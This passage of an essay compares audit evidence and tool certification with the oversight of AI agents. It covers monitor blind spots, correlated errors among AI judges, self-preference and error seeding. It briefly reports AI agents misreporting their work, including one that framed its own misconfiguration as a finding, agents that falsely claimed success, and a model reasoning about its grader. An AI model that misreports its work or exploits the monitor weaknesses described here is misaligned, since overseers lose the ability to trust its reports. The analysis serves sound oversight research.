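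Auditors can also resist a human specialist's advice when that specialist has relied on AI. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with highly experienced auditors recruited in the Netherlands. In the hypothetical case, a client had proposed an aggressive discount rate, the rate that converts future income into a present value. A valuation specialist gave the same warning about it in every version of the case, but relied more heavily on AI in some versions than in others.

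Before reading the case, some auditors wrote about their weakest professional skill, which was often data analytics or IT, and others wrote about their strongest. Only those who had written about a weakness gave less weight to advice that relied heavily on AI and considered the specialist less competent. Peecher and colleagues conclude that some apparent algorithm aversion is self-protection by people who fear that their own expertise is losing its value.

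The auditors who discounted the tool's advice became more willing to accept the client's aggressive figure. Distrusting the tool can make an auditor less skeptical of the client, even though it may look like skepticism. Automation bias can also leave the client's figure uncorrected, so an audit firm could not tell from an uncorrected estimate which mistake its auditors had made.

### Which remedies worked

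Some remedies reduce trust in weak evidence. In a second experiment, Glover and colleagues asked some participants to describe the weaknesses of the crude calculation before seeing its result. Auditors who did this rated the calculation as weaker evidence than other auditors did. The exercise made no difference to graduate auditing students, probably because they knew too little about what makes such a test reliable. Peters reduced automation bias by putting auditors in a "counterarguing" mindset, in which they looked for arguments against what they read.

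Other remedies increase reliance on a tool. Writing about a professional strength prevented the defensive reaction that Peecher and colleagues had found. Their second experiment added a neutral group who wrote about their commute, and auditors who had written about a strength also gave AI-based advice more weight than this group did (Moone, 2026, *Study*).

Cao, Duh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Auditors’ Reliance on Data Analytics under Inspection Risk*, studied the fear that inspectors would second-guess evidence from analytics. They prompted auditors from the four largest firms to adopt either a fixed mindset, the belief that ability cannot change, or a growth mindset, the belief that it can. A high risk of inspection made auditors given the fixed-mindset prompt rely less on analytics and those given the growth-mindset prompt rely more. This difference could help explain why the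 same regulator discourages some auditors from using analytics but not others.

The evidence on transparency is more limited. *Tell Me More?* compared more and less detailed explanations of a specialist's methods, and auditors who received less detail showed signs of algorithm aversion. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) suggests that auditors judge evidence by its source when they are not thinking deeply about it. A fuller explanation could give them something better to judge than the source, but a fluent explanation of a wrong answer might also persuade them.

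People also seem more willing to use a tool if they can influence it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), cited in Li's review, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. Their participants were not auditors, but the finding is consistent with the Dutch experiment in which auditors who had helped to build a test were more likely to act on its results.

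These remedies worked in experiments where the researchers knew whether trust should rise or fall. Glover and colleagues used a weak test, so it was better for auditors to trust it less, while Peecher and colleagues used good advice, which deserved more trust. An audit firm usually does not know in advance whether a result is right. Encouraging auditors to feel comfortable with a poor tool could make their judgment worse. Ideally, a remedy would help auditors tell good output from bad, and testing for that requires an experiment that includes both.

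### Explaining the two mistakes together

One possible explanation is that people distrust machines on subjective tasks and trust them on objective ones. Psychologists have found some evidence for this outside auditing. It also fits the broad contrast between estimating loan losses, where auditors discounted the AI, and routine testing, where overreliance seems more likely. But in the loan experiment, the source of the advice mattered more when the client's process was more structured. If subjectivity were the whole explanation, we might have expected the source to matter more when the process relied more on judgment.

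More uncertainty doesn't always make people avoid algorithms. Gies Business' *Study* (2025) describes two experiments by Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford, in which experienced auditors and people with business degrees valued a patent. They relied more on an algorithm that learned from new information than on a fixed one, and the gap widened as the patent's value became more uncertain. The experiments suggest that trust depends on whether a particular tool seems suited to the task, but they don't show whether people would have preferred a human, because both sources were algorithms.

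The trouble of challenging a client explains more of the results. An auditor who accepts a clean result avoids the extra testing and the argument with the client that acting on a contrary result can involve. This fits the finding that 56 of 68 auditors preferred to find no difference. But trouble with the client alone cannot explain the loan experiment, because disagreeing with the bank would have been just as difficult whether the evidence came from people or from Amadeus.

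Most of the findings fit the idea that auditors' trust in a tool depends on whether it agrees with the client or with their boss. Auditors overrated a crude calculation that supported the client's figure, and when they had a supposedly sophisticated tool, they gave too much weight to evidence that suited the partner. They gave too little weight to an AI system that contradicted a client with a plausible case. On this account, people cite a tool's sophistication to help justify an answer they want, but use the fact that it is a machine as an excuse for not acting on an unwelcome one.

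This explanation is still a hypothesis. Glover and colleagues varied whether the result was clean, but not whether a person or a machine produced it. The loan experiment varied the source, but the evidence always contradicted the client. A direct test would vary both, giving each auditor either a clean result or a warning, from either a person or an AI. If the explanation is right, auditors should trust the AI's clean results at least as much as the person's, but trust its warnings less than the person's. The researchers would also need to vary separately how much work a challenge creates, because a result that contradicts the client usually creates more work.

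### People judging AI output with AI help

This suggests that people reviewing an AI overseer's output are likely to check less carefully when it reports no problem, and to discount its warnings when the overseen model has a plausible explanation or a warning would delay a release. Given the audit record, the simpler prediction that people will generally underuse an overseer's output because it comes from a machine already looks doubtful.

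*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI help performed better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

People working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone mainly on tasks that involved making decisions, which is what a reviewer does when judging whether an agent misbehaved. They did better on tasks that involved creating content. Combinations also tended to do better when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. The experiments covered many kinds of task, mostly unrelated to overseeing AI, so they are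 indirect evidence.

Adding an AI overseer could make review worse. Suppose 100 agent runs contain misconduct. A reviewer working alone would catch 70 of them, and the overseer flags 60. The reviewer confirms all 60 flags. If the reviewer also reads the other 40 as carefully as before and catches 70 per cent of them, the pair finds 88. But if the overseer's clean verdicts lead the reviewer to skim those 40 and catch only five, the pair finds 65, fewer than the reviewer would have found alone. If the runs the overseer misses are also harder for a person to judge, the pair would find fewer than 88 even with careful review.

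In a test much closer to this situation, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check whether statements in AI output were true, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The help improved accuracy overall, but people relied too much on the fact-checker when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing them only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

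This result suggests that more transparency is too simple a remedy. Explaining the overseer's verdict to a reviewer can make it more convincing even when it is wrong. With the raw evidence, the reviewer can reach a separate conclusion, though this takes more time. In auditing, less explanation led to signs of algorithm aversion, so more explanation may help where people trust a tool too little but do harm where they trust it too much.

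Jain and colleagues also found a better use for the AI's confidence: deciding which judgments to take from the AI and which to take from people. The combined ratings were more accurate than either source alone. A confidence score can therefore help send the right cases to reviewers even if they never see it.

Sending an AI's doubtful cases to people works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. *READY or Not* shows that systems with similar accuracy can differ considerably in how well they pick out doubtful cases. AI agents examined patient records, answered questions such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan, and stated their confidence. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent. To meet a target of 76 per cent reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6 per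 cent. The study compared rules for sending cases to people, and did not test whether seeing the AI's answer would bias them.

Few experiments have tested human oversight this directly. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), a researcher discussing AI in schools says people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it.

The prediction about clean verdicts is the best supported, with evidence from auditing, the experiment on fact-checkers and, less directly, the meta-analysis. The fact-checking experiment is also evidence against general algorithm aversion, because people who saw an AI's verdict relied on it too much.

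The prediction about unwelcome warnings remains open. A person rating the truth of a statement usually has nothing to lose by agreeing with an AI that calls it false, but an engineer who receives an alert about a model a week before its launch may have a lot to lose. The model's account of what it did could also seem as reasonable as the bank's structured estimate. A developer could test the prediction by comparing how its staff respond to equally well-founded alerts before a launch and at quieter times.

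Developers can act on the risk of clean verdicts before that result is in. They could ask reviewers to record their own judgment before seeing the overseer's, or to list the kinds of misconduct the overseer might miss before opening its report. The second approach resembles the exercise that worked for experienced auditors, and it would probably also depend on reviewers knowing how the overseer can fail.

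## Evidence supplied by the party being checked

Even auditors who trust a tool the right amount can reach the wrong conclusion if the company they are auditing can alter the data. For example, an analytic might match every sales invoice to a shipping record to check that the company delivered what it billed for. An employee who can edit both records can hide invented sales by adding a shipping record for each fake invoice, so that the tool finds a match for every one.

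Under the earlier formula, a clean result from such a test is no evidence against this fraud. Suppose the chance of a material misstatement is 5 per cent before the test. The tool will report differences only for unrelated reasons, such as late paperwork, which are as common in honest accounts as in fraudulent ones. Its detection rate therefore equals its false positive rate, and the chance of a misstatement after a clean result is still 5 per cent. Getting delivery records straight from the carrier would help, because the employee cannot edit them, but better matching software would not.

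### Relevance, reliability, accuracy and completeness

Under AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, evidence must be relevant and reliable. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) explains these terms. Relevance is the relationship between the evidence and the claim the auditor is testing, such as the claim that recorded sales took place. It depends on the design and timing of the test and on how detailed the evidence is. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor checking the value of homes that secure a set of loans learns more from local home prices than from prices that mix homes with commercial buildings.

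The reliability of audit evidence depends on its nature and source and on how the auditor obtained it. Evidence the auditor gets directly is more reliable than evidence that comes through someone else, and an original document is more reliable than a copy. A company's own information is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it.

Auditors must also consider whether the information a company gives them is accurate and complete. Full-population testing doesn't remove this need, because a tool that tests every entry in a file still misses any that the company left out.

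The same four properties matter for the records of an AI agent. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Property | Problem in an audit | Problem in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Invoices show what a company billed, not what it delivered | A list of commands shows what an agent did, not why |
| Reliability | The company supplies a copy of its own bank statement | The agent supplies a summary of its own test results |
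| Accuracy | A pension file contains wrong dates of birth | A log gives the wrong outcome for a command |
| Completeness | A list of equipment purchases omits some of them | A log omits part of a long session |

### What inspectors found

Auditors often do too little to test the data they rely on. In both the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles, about 17 per cent of the PCAOB's comment forms described an auditor who had not done enough to test the accuracy and completeness of data or reports, or the controls over them. The figure covers information from the audited company and from service organisations, which are outside firms that process transactions or keep records for the company.

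A comment form is the inspectors' first notice to an audit firm of a deficiency they have seen. The 17 per cent is therefore a share of those notices, and the share of all inspected audits with this problem could be quite different. Some of the comments later became published inspection findings, which the PCAOB reserves for cases where it believes the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The figure covers cases where auditors had not done enough to check whether the data were right, so it does not measure how often the data were wrong.

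Several of the deficiencies would undermine an analytic, though the inspectors' findings were not specific to analytics. Some auditors chose items to test from a company's list without checking that the list was complete, even for accounts with a significant risk of misstatement. Inspectors found deficiencies in how auditors tested the data for a software-assisted correlation analysis, which measures how closely different factors move together. They also repeatedly found that auditors predicted a company's revenue from system-generated reports without assessing whether the reports were reliable.

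According to the PCAOB, its Investor Advisory Group was also concerned that auditors who used analytics might rely too much on information produced by the company. A review by PCAOB staff gives some support to this concern. All of the tools that the six largest US firms reported for the 2023 inspection year used company data, and only about 20 per cent also used data from third parties. Auditors using the other tools could still compare the results with outside evidence by hand.

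The inspection figures predate the PCAOB's 2024 amendments, which added a requirement on this subject. Most companies' first full-year audits under the amendments will finish in 2027, so inspectors cannot yet tell whether the requirement has reduced the problem.

### Outside information that arrives through the company

A customer's purchase order is normally good evidence of a sale because it comes from outside the company. But auditors often receive purchase orders, bank statements and shipping data as electronic files from the company's own systems. Someone at the company could have changed or deleted entries beforehand, and the older standards had no specific requirement about this.

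Under the new paragraph .10A of AS 1105, the auditor must first understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, including any changes the company made. The auditor must then either test the information for changes and evaluate their effect, or test the company's controls over handling it.

The auditor could compare purchase order data in the company's system with the order the customer originally sent, or an interest rate with the US Treasury's figure. The PCAOB accepts that some changes are harmless, such as converting European dates to the American format, but a change to the customer's details, the quantity or the amount could make the information unreliable.

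Audit firms found the second step unclear. The Center for Audit Quality's *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025) asked the regulator to postpone paragraph .10A and consider whether it needed written guidance or a further amendment. The PCAOB kept the effective date, but about two months later it issued a *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025).

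The policy statement changed how the PCAOB will enforce .10A but not its wording. The PCAOB will not treat it as a violation if an auditor skips the separate testing in the second step after concluding that there is no more than a remote possibility that a change has made the information unreliable. The risk of misstatement, the importance of the information to the audit and the results of procedures such as the first step must support this conclusion. The PCAOB (2025) then published illustrative examples on 1 October.

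This saves work where the risk is low. It also makes the audit depend more on the first step, and an auditor probably learns much about a company's process from its own staff. A manager who had altered the purchase orders would be an unreliable source on how the company handles them.

Paragraph .10A also covers only what happens to information after it reaches the company. If a customer colludes in a fraud and sends a false purchase order, the auditor can confirm that nobody altered it and still have false evidence. The auditor needs other evidence, such as proof of delivery or payment, to deal with that risk.

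### What the overseen model writes about itself

An AI overseer may read a record of an agent's actions, the agent's explanation of them, and the reasoning the agent wrote while working. The developer's own computers can record which commands ran and what they returned, so the developer need not rely on the agent for the record of actions. Auditors rarely have this advantage, because the client runs the warehouse and its computers.

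The explanation and the reasoning come from the overseen model itself. They can be very useful, as when Anthropic's rater found signs in Mythos 5.1's training transcripts that the model was reasoning about its grader. But they resemble a manager's answer to an auditor's question, which the PCAOB lets auditors use only if they have evidence to judge whether it is right. The computer's own records may provide that evidence for an action, but there may be nothing outside the model to compare with its stated reason.

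A model's account of its work can mislead without any sign of intent to deceive. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of AI models on ordinary work from Epoch AI, a research group. In one task, a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. It set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could process, so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The write-up alone would have looked coherent to an overseer, but access to the settings and the failed runs could have let it trace the problem to Astra's mistake.

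Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the improvement reported in that paper. The article's subtitle warns that AI "will claim otherwise", and an overseer would need the measured results to check such a claim. Reading the transcript may not be enough, since even the strongest AI judge in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* missed most false reports of success.

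The inspection record predicts that people overseeing AI systems will rely on logs without checking that they are complete. The gap in OpenAI's monitoring of Codex in mid-2026 partly fits this prediction, although OpenAI's own staff found it, so they were evidently checking. To produce a figure comparable to the PCAOB's, outside reviewers would have to record, for many safety claims, whether the developer had tested the logs behind each one.

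### Two checkers with the same blind spots

A developer might deal with an unreliable overseer by adding another. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same things.

Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10 per cent of an agent's bad actions. If their mistakes are independent, the second will catch nine in ten of the actions that the first missed, so together they miss 1 per cent. If their mistakes are fully correlated, the second misses everything the first did, and together they still miss 10 per cent. The invoices and shipping records at the start of this section failed in the same way, because one person controlled both.

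Real checkers fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the overlap. If the checkers' miss rates are m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, then

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

When both miss rates are 10 per cent, this becomes 1 per cent plus ρ times 9 per cent.

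| Correlation between mistakes (ρ) | Both checkers miss | Missed out of 10,000 bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 325 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 550 |
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.25, which sounds low, more than triples the number of bad actions that get past both checkers.

Gorbett and colleagues measured about that level. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether statements were true, and compared every available pair on five datasets. The models' mistakes had an average correlation of 0.25. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 per cent of the statements that both models in a typical pair accepted were false.

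They also tried reading the models' internal calculations with probes, small classifiers of the kind OpenAI uses in the first layer of its monitoring. Both probes in a pair accepted 9.1 per cent of false statements, compared with 13.3 per cent for pairs of written answers. The probes did better because each was more accurate, even though their mistakes were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

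In this simple test, the models answered yes or no without reasoning first, and they judged fixed statements rather than each other's work. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that mistakes may be more correlated when one model judges what another has written, so the numbers are a rough guide to the size of the problem, not an estimate for any company's overseers.

### Does a different developer help?

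Auditors must be independent of their clients, so the obvious remedy is to take the second checker from another developer. Models with a common origin do seem to share more mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they had the same developer or underlying architecture.

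But choosing a checker from a different family did little to reduce joint mistakes in the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues. With one type of probe, the average correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, and the share of false statements that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent among individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

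In the two-checker example, with miss rates of 10 per cent, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. Halving both miss rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces joint misses to 2 per cent. An independent but careless checker may therefore be worse than a careful one that shares some of the other checker's blind spots.

Better models may not bring all of that gain, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If the correlation rose to 0.6 as the miss rates halved, joint misses would be 3.1 per cent instead of 2 per cent. The pair would still improve, but by much less than each checker's accuracy alone would suggest.

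*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared large language models with specialised decision models from two vendors and found that they were often wrong on the same cases. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at higher effort settings. Shared training could explain this, but so could instructions that left some conventions unstated, or cases where the human raters disagreed. Under either of the last two explanations, part of the apparent shared error may be a problem with the answer key.

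Adding many more judges does not solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), the errors of ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21, and the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. This matches the standard formula for the effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At the same correlation, 100 judges would be equivalent to about 4.6 independent judges, and no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 4.8.

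In up to 28 per cent of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors. A developer that reported a unanimous panel of ten AI judges as ten separate pieces of evidence would make the same mistake as an auditor who counted ten copies of one invoice as ten invoices.

### Models that prefer their own work

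AI judges can also favour their own output, and Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery and colleagues as evidence. Self-preference differs from a shared blind spot because the judge may be able to recognise the better answer and still not choose it. The judge's own output might sometimes be better, so a good test needs an outside standard of quality.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six recent models on real tasks from its work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. A model that rated its output on these tasks as equal to acceptable human work would therefore be overrating it.

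*When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models did not show less self-preference and sometimes showed more.

These findings about self-preference concern judgments of quality, and a monitor that reads an agent's log for signs of misconduct may not favour its own model's behaviour in the same way. The findings apply more directly when a model grades training attempts, reviews code that a copy of it wrote, or assesses a report on its own developer's models. Anthropic did something close to the last of these when it had Mythos 5 review the alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 pointed out omissions, so the review had some value, but an accounting firm could not use a reviewer with that connection to a client as an independent check.

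### Making the evidence harder to influence

The PCAOB's auditing standards contain a useful list of factors for judging the data behind an analytic. The factors include whether the data came from outside the company or, if not, from people who were not responsible for the figure being tested. Auditors should also consider whether a reliable system produced the data, whether anyone has tested the data, and whether the auditor's expectations draw on a variety of sources.

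Most of this carries over to AI. A developer can give the overseer records that the overseen model did not write and cannot change, and have it check the model's explanations against those records. The developer can count the sessions its computers ran and compare the total with the number the overseer read. It can also reserve the most thorough checks for the most serious risks, as the PCAOB's policy on .10A allows. But an auditor who judges that alteration is a remote possibility can draw on long experience of similar companies and systems, while a developer has much less experience with each new model.

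Records from a separate source do not help when two overseers misread them in the same way. To find shared errors, Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples for which people already know the right answers. A developer can use these to measure each overseer's accuracy and identify the mistakes they share, then choose how to combine their votes on new cases. This would test the particular pair or panel in use, which matters because pairs varied so much in the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues.

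Trusted examples take time to prepare, and sometimes nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues therefore developed a check that needs no answer key. They gave each model two statements of which exactly one had to be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models each accept both, they must have made the same mistake.

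This check gives only a minimum count of shared mistakes, because two models can make the same mistake without contradicting themselves. In the paper's example, two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory statements, one true and one false, and both accept the false statement in ten pairs. In six of those, both also accept the true statement, so the check reveals the mistake. In the other four, both accept only the false statement, which the check can't distinguish from agreement on the truth. An auditor has the same difficulty when a forged invoice matches a forged shipping record.

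People therefore need to read some of the cases that the overseers agree are fine, just as the FRC expects auditors to have evidence about items that a tool did not flag. They may be able to choose those cases better than at random. Gorbett and colleagues took statements that two probes had both accepted and trained a detector to rank them by how likely they were to be false. On four datasets, 31 to 48 per cent of the statements it ranked in the top tenth were false, compared with 5 to 18 per cent of a random selection. The detector was much less accurate on types of data it had not seen in training, so a developer that moved its agents to a new kind of work would need new examples with known answers.

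## Who tests the tools, and whether audits improved

In Britain, the large audit firms check that their own tools work before auditors rely on them, and the regulator, the FRC, reviews how they do it. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) covers the six largest firms: BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. It draws on the firms' answers to questions, their written policies and a small sample of tools. The FRC sent the questions in April 2024, met each firm that summer and published its findings in June 2025, so the findings describe practice in 2024, and firms may have changed their processes since.

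The FRC uses the word "certification" for the whole process, from deciding that auditors need a tool, through designing and testing it, to maintaining it after release.

### Approval before use

At all six firms, anyone who wants to buy or build a tool must first make a formal business case. The firms generally prefer to take a tool from their international network, and if the network has none, most would rather build one than buy one. Specialists in audit method usually join early to make sure the tool fits how the firm performs audits.

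Before releasing a tool centrally, all six firms test whether it works as intended and produces reliable output from the data it receives. The testers may compare the tool's results with what they expected, or read its code. The tool's owner, the method specialists and the business typically have to approve it. Firms often then pilot it on real audits, and some choose lower-risk ones.

Such a test can confirm that a tool follows its specification, but not that the specification is good. Suppose a tester gives the revenue-matching tool 1,000 made-up sales, 50 of which have no matching debit to cash or receivables. If the tool flags exactly those 50, it passes. It would still miss an invented sale that an employee had recorded as money owed by a customer.

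Some tools never go through a central test. When auditors write a routine for a single audit, in a language such as SQL or Python, the audit team has to check it itself. Most firms required the team to fill in a template and keep it on the audit file, although the wording of some templates suggested that this was optional. Some firms also left the checking to audit teams when only a few teams used a tool.

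A few older tools had not been formally certified because auditors were already using them when their firms introduced certification. The firms told the FRC that they had tested these tools at the time, though with less formal records. Firms also differed in how they treated tools that their international networks had already certified. Two firms gave each of these tools a British owner and certified it again in Britain, while at the other extreme a British firm might do no further testing.

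### Limits, retesting and monitoring

Only two of the six firms recorded a tool's limitations, or restrictions on its use, in the certification template. The others said they told auditors about limitations through training and guidance where relevant. But firms typically provided formal training only for global tools they expected many teams to use. An auditor with a less common tool would have to rely on written guidance or a template.

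All the firms agreed that the audit team must check whether the data going into a tool is complete and accurate, but some certification documents did not say so explicitly. The requirement seems worth stating, because the PCAOB's inspectors often found that American auditors had done too little to test their data.

Most firms recertified a tool only when someone changed it. They generally relied on the tool's owner to notice when a change required a new test, a process the FRC described as informal. Two firms asked owners to confirm every year whether there had been significant changes or problems. One firm required recertification at least every three years, even if the tool hadn't changed.

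A tool can become less useful without changing. If a shop starts selling gift cards, last year's matching rule will flag thousands of legitimate sales. The same rule will catch fewer false entries if a dishonest manager learns which accounts the tool reads and moves the entries elsewhere. A firm that retests only after changing the tool would not look for either problem. Retesting on a fixed schedule helps, although a company's business can change a lot in three years.

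Once a tool was in use, the firms mostly tracked how many people used it. They did this for only some of the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences, and one firm compared usage with targets. None formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. The FRC encouraged them to develop such measures so they could put resources into the tools that helped most and identify those that did not help.

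The firms also did not generally check whether teams were using only approved, current versions. They relied instead on preventive measures such as blocking unauthorised downloads and removing old versions from staff computers.

### AI tools and the regulator's later reports

In 2024 some firms were beginning to use machine learning to find unusual journal entries or sales. They used generative AI only for assistants such as chatbots, not to produce audit evidence. The firms accepted that their certification processes might not deal with the risks of AI, and planned to expand those processes. The FRC said the additions might cover the underlying model's origin, version and training data, how well people can interpret its output, and whether that output is biased. Because auditors were already using such tools, the FRC urged the firms to make the changes as soon as possible.

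The FRC (2025) published its first guidance on AI in audit alongside the review. The guidance works through a hypothetical AI tool and sets out principles for documenting real ones, including those bought from outside suppliers. It covers both older machine learning and generative AI, and says the right amount of explanation depends on how auditors use the tool. It creates no new requirements. A firm could follow the guidance and document how its tool works without knowing whether the tool improves audits.

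A year later, the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) described audit quality as "broadly stable". The review covers firms that audit organisations of particular public importance, such as listed companies and banks. Most of the largest firms were still strengthening their systems for managing quality, including how they monitor those systems and fix problems. The FRC saw sustained improvement among these firms, but their inspection results still varied between audits. At the other firms, half of the inspected audits needed more than limited improvement.

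Inspectors kept finding problems in areas that need judgement and a willingness to challenge the company, including revenue, inventory and valuations. Firms had routinely used analytics on revenue for several years, according to the 2025 review. This does not show that the tools failed, because the auditors who fell short may not have used them, or may have done worse without them. The problems may also have involved questions that no ledger test could answer.

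### Whether audits got better

The best-known attempt to connect AI with audit outcomes is *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* (Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues, 2022). It used more than 310,000 résumés from the 36 largest audit firms to estimate how many AI specialists each firm employed, then compared this with restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. An increase of one standard deviation in a firm's recent AI investment was associated with a 5 per cent reduction in the likelihood of a restatement, 0.9 per cent lower audit fees and, after four years, 7.1 per cent fewer accounting staff.

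These results predate the use of generative AI in auditing. The AI specialists worked in a handful of central teams, so the researchers could link a firm's hiring to its restatements but could not link a particular tool to the audits where it was used.

Better firms may also adopt the tools first. Suppose careful firms have restatements on 2 per cent of their audits and less careful firms on 4 per cent. If only the careful firms buy a tool that does nothing, its users will still have half the restatement rate of other firms.

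Researchers can partly solve this problem by comparing each firm with itself over time, so that the effects of a firm's long-standing carefulness aren't attributed to AI. But a firm that hires AI specialists may also train its auditors better or drop its riskiest clients in the same years. Either change could reduce restatements even if the AI had no effect.

Firms' own pilots would be even harder to interpret. Some firms pilot new tools on lower-risk audits, so comparing those audits with the rest would make almost any tool look good. A firm could learn much more by choosing at random which offices get the tool first and comparing them with offices that don't have it yet. Firms often introduce tools in stages anyway, so the main drawback would be making some eager offices wait. The firm would still need a good measure of how many errors its auditors missed.

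### Why missed errors are hard to count

A restatement happens only if an auditor misses an error and someone later discovers it. As a simplification,

restatement rate = share of audits that miss a material error × chance that the error later comes to light

A new tool can affect both. An auditor who uses it on this year's accounts may find a mistake that everyone missed last year, which leads to a restatement. The table uses invented numbers to show what could follow.

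| Situation | Audits that miss an error | Errors that later come to light | Restatement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 6% | 50% | 3% |
| The tool reduces misses | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| The tool also uncovers old errors | 4% | 75% | 3% |
| The tool only makes people less suspicious | 6% | 33% | 2% |

In the third row, audits have improved by a third, but the restatement rate is unchanged. In the last row, audits are no better, and restatements have fallen because fewer people recheck the accounts. That could happen if the company, its directors and next year's auditor take a clean result from a full-population test to mean that there is nothing to find.

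Restatements are also rare. An audit firm with 200 clients and a 3 per cent restatement rate would expect six a year, but could easily have four or eight by chance. Researchers would need about 3,800 audits with the tool and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 3 to 2 per cent with the usual significance test. One firm would probably take years to collect that many, and would change its tools several times along the way.

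Inspection grades arrive sooner, but they mainly reflect whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support the opinion, not whether the opinion was right. An auditor can do too little work on accounts that happen to be right, or work carefully and still miss a well-hidden fraud. The inspector might miss the fraud too, since the file contains the same forged documents that misled the auditor.

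Grades are also hard to compare over time, because regulators do not choose which audits to inspect purely at random. The FRC is now focusing more on the greatest risks and reducing the scope of inspections at smaller firms. If inspectors concentrate on harder audits, average grades could fall even though the quality of auditors' work has not changed. The FRC does not intend its annual review to be used to compare firms directly.

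Firms can count users automatically through software licences, but nobody has a list of the errors that auditors missed. This makes the firms' failure to measure the effect on quality seem less careless.

### Counting use before effectiveness in AI oversight

Developers of AI overseers have the same difficulty. They can easily count the records an overseer reads and the alerts it sends, but not the misconduct it misses, because that produces no alert. Auditing's track record therefore predicts that developers will measure how much an overseer is used before they measure how well it works.

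Some of the evidence on AI oversight fits what auditing predicts. The figures OpenAI released in March 2026 on its internal monitor were mostly about volume: how many trajectories it had read, how little traffic it left out and how many alerts it had sent. None of these measures what share of real misconduct the monitor caught.

The prediction holds less well for overseers that approve or block agents' actions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detection rates for these overseers, using synthetic or planted cases. That is more evidence than the British audit firms had when the FRC asked them about the effect of their tools, though it is closer to the tests those firms run before release. A detection rate on prepared cases does not measure how many harmful actions the overseer prevents in ordinary use, or whether people handle its alerts well. Outside researchers have also begun to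 test developers' monitoring and publish the weaknesses they find.

Developers probably have more reason than audit firms to retest their overseers often. An overseer's code may stay the same while the model it watches is replaced every few months. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, points out that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last. For example, a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning will become less useful if later agents write down less of their reasoning. A developer that retested only when the tool changed, as most of the British firms did, would miss this decline.

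### Planting errors in the review stream

A developer that has no list of errors can create one by mixing records of known misconduct with ordinary records. It can then count how many of the planted records the overseer and the reviewers find without being told which they are. Software engineers have long used a similar method, called error seeding, to estimate how many bugs remain in a program.

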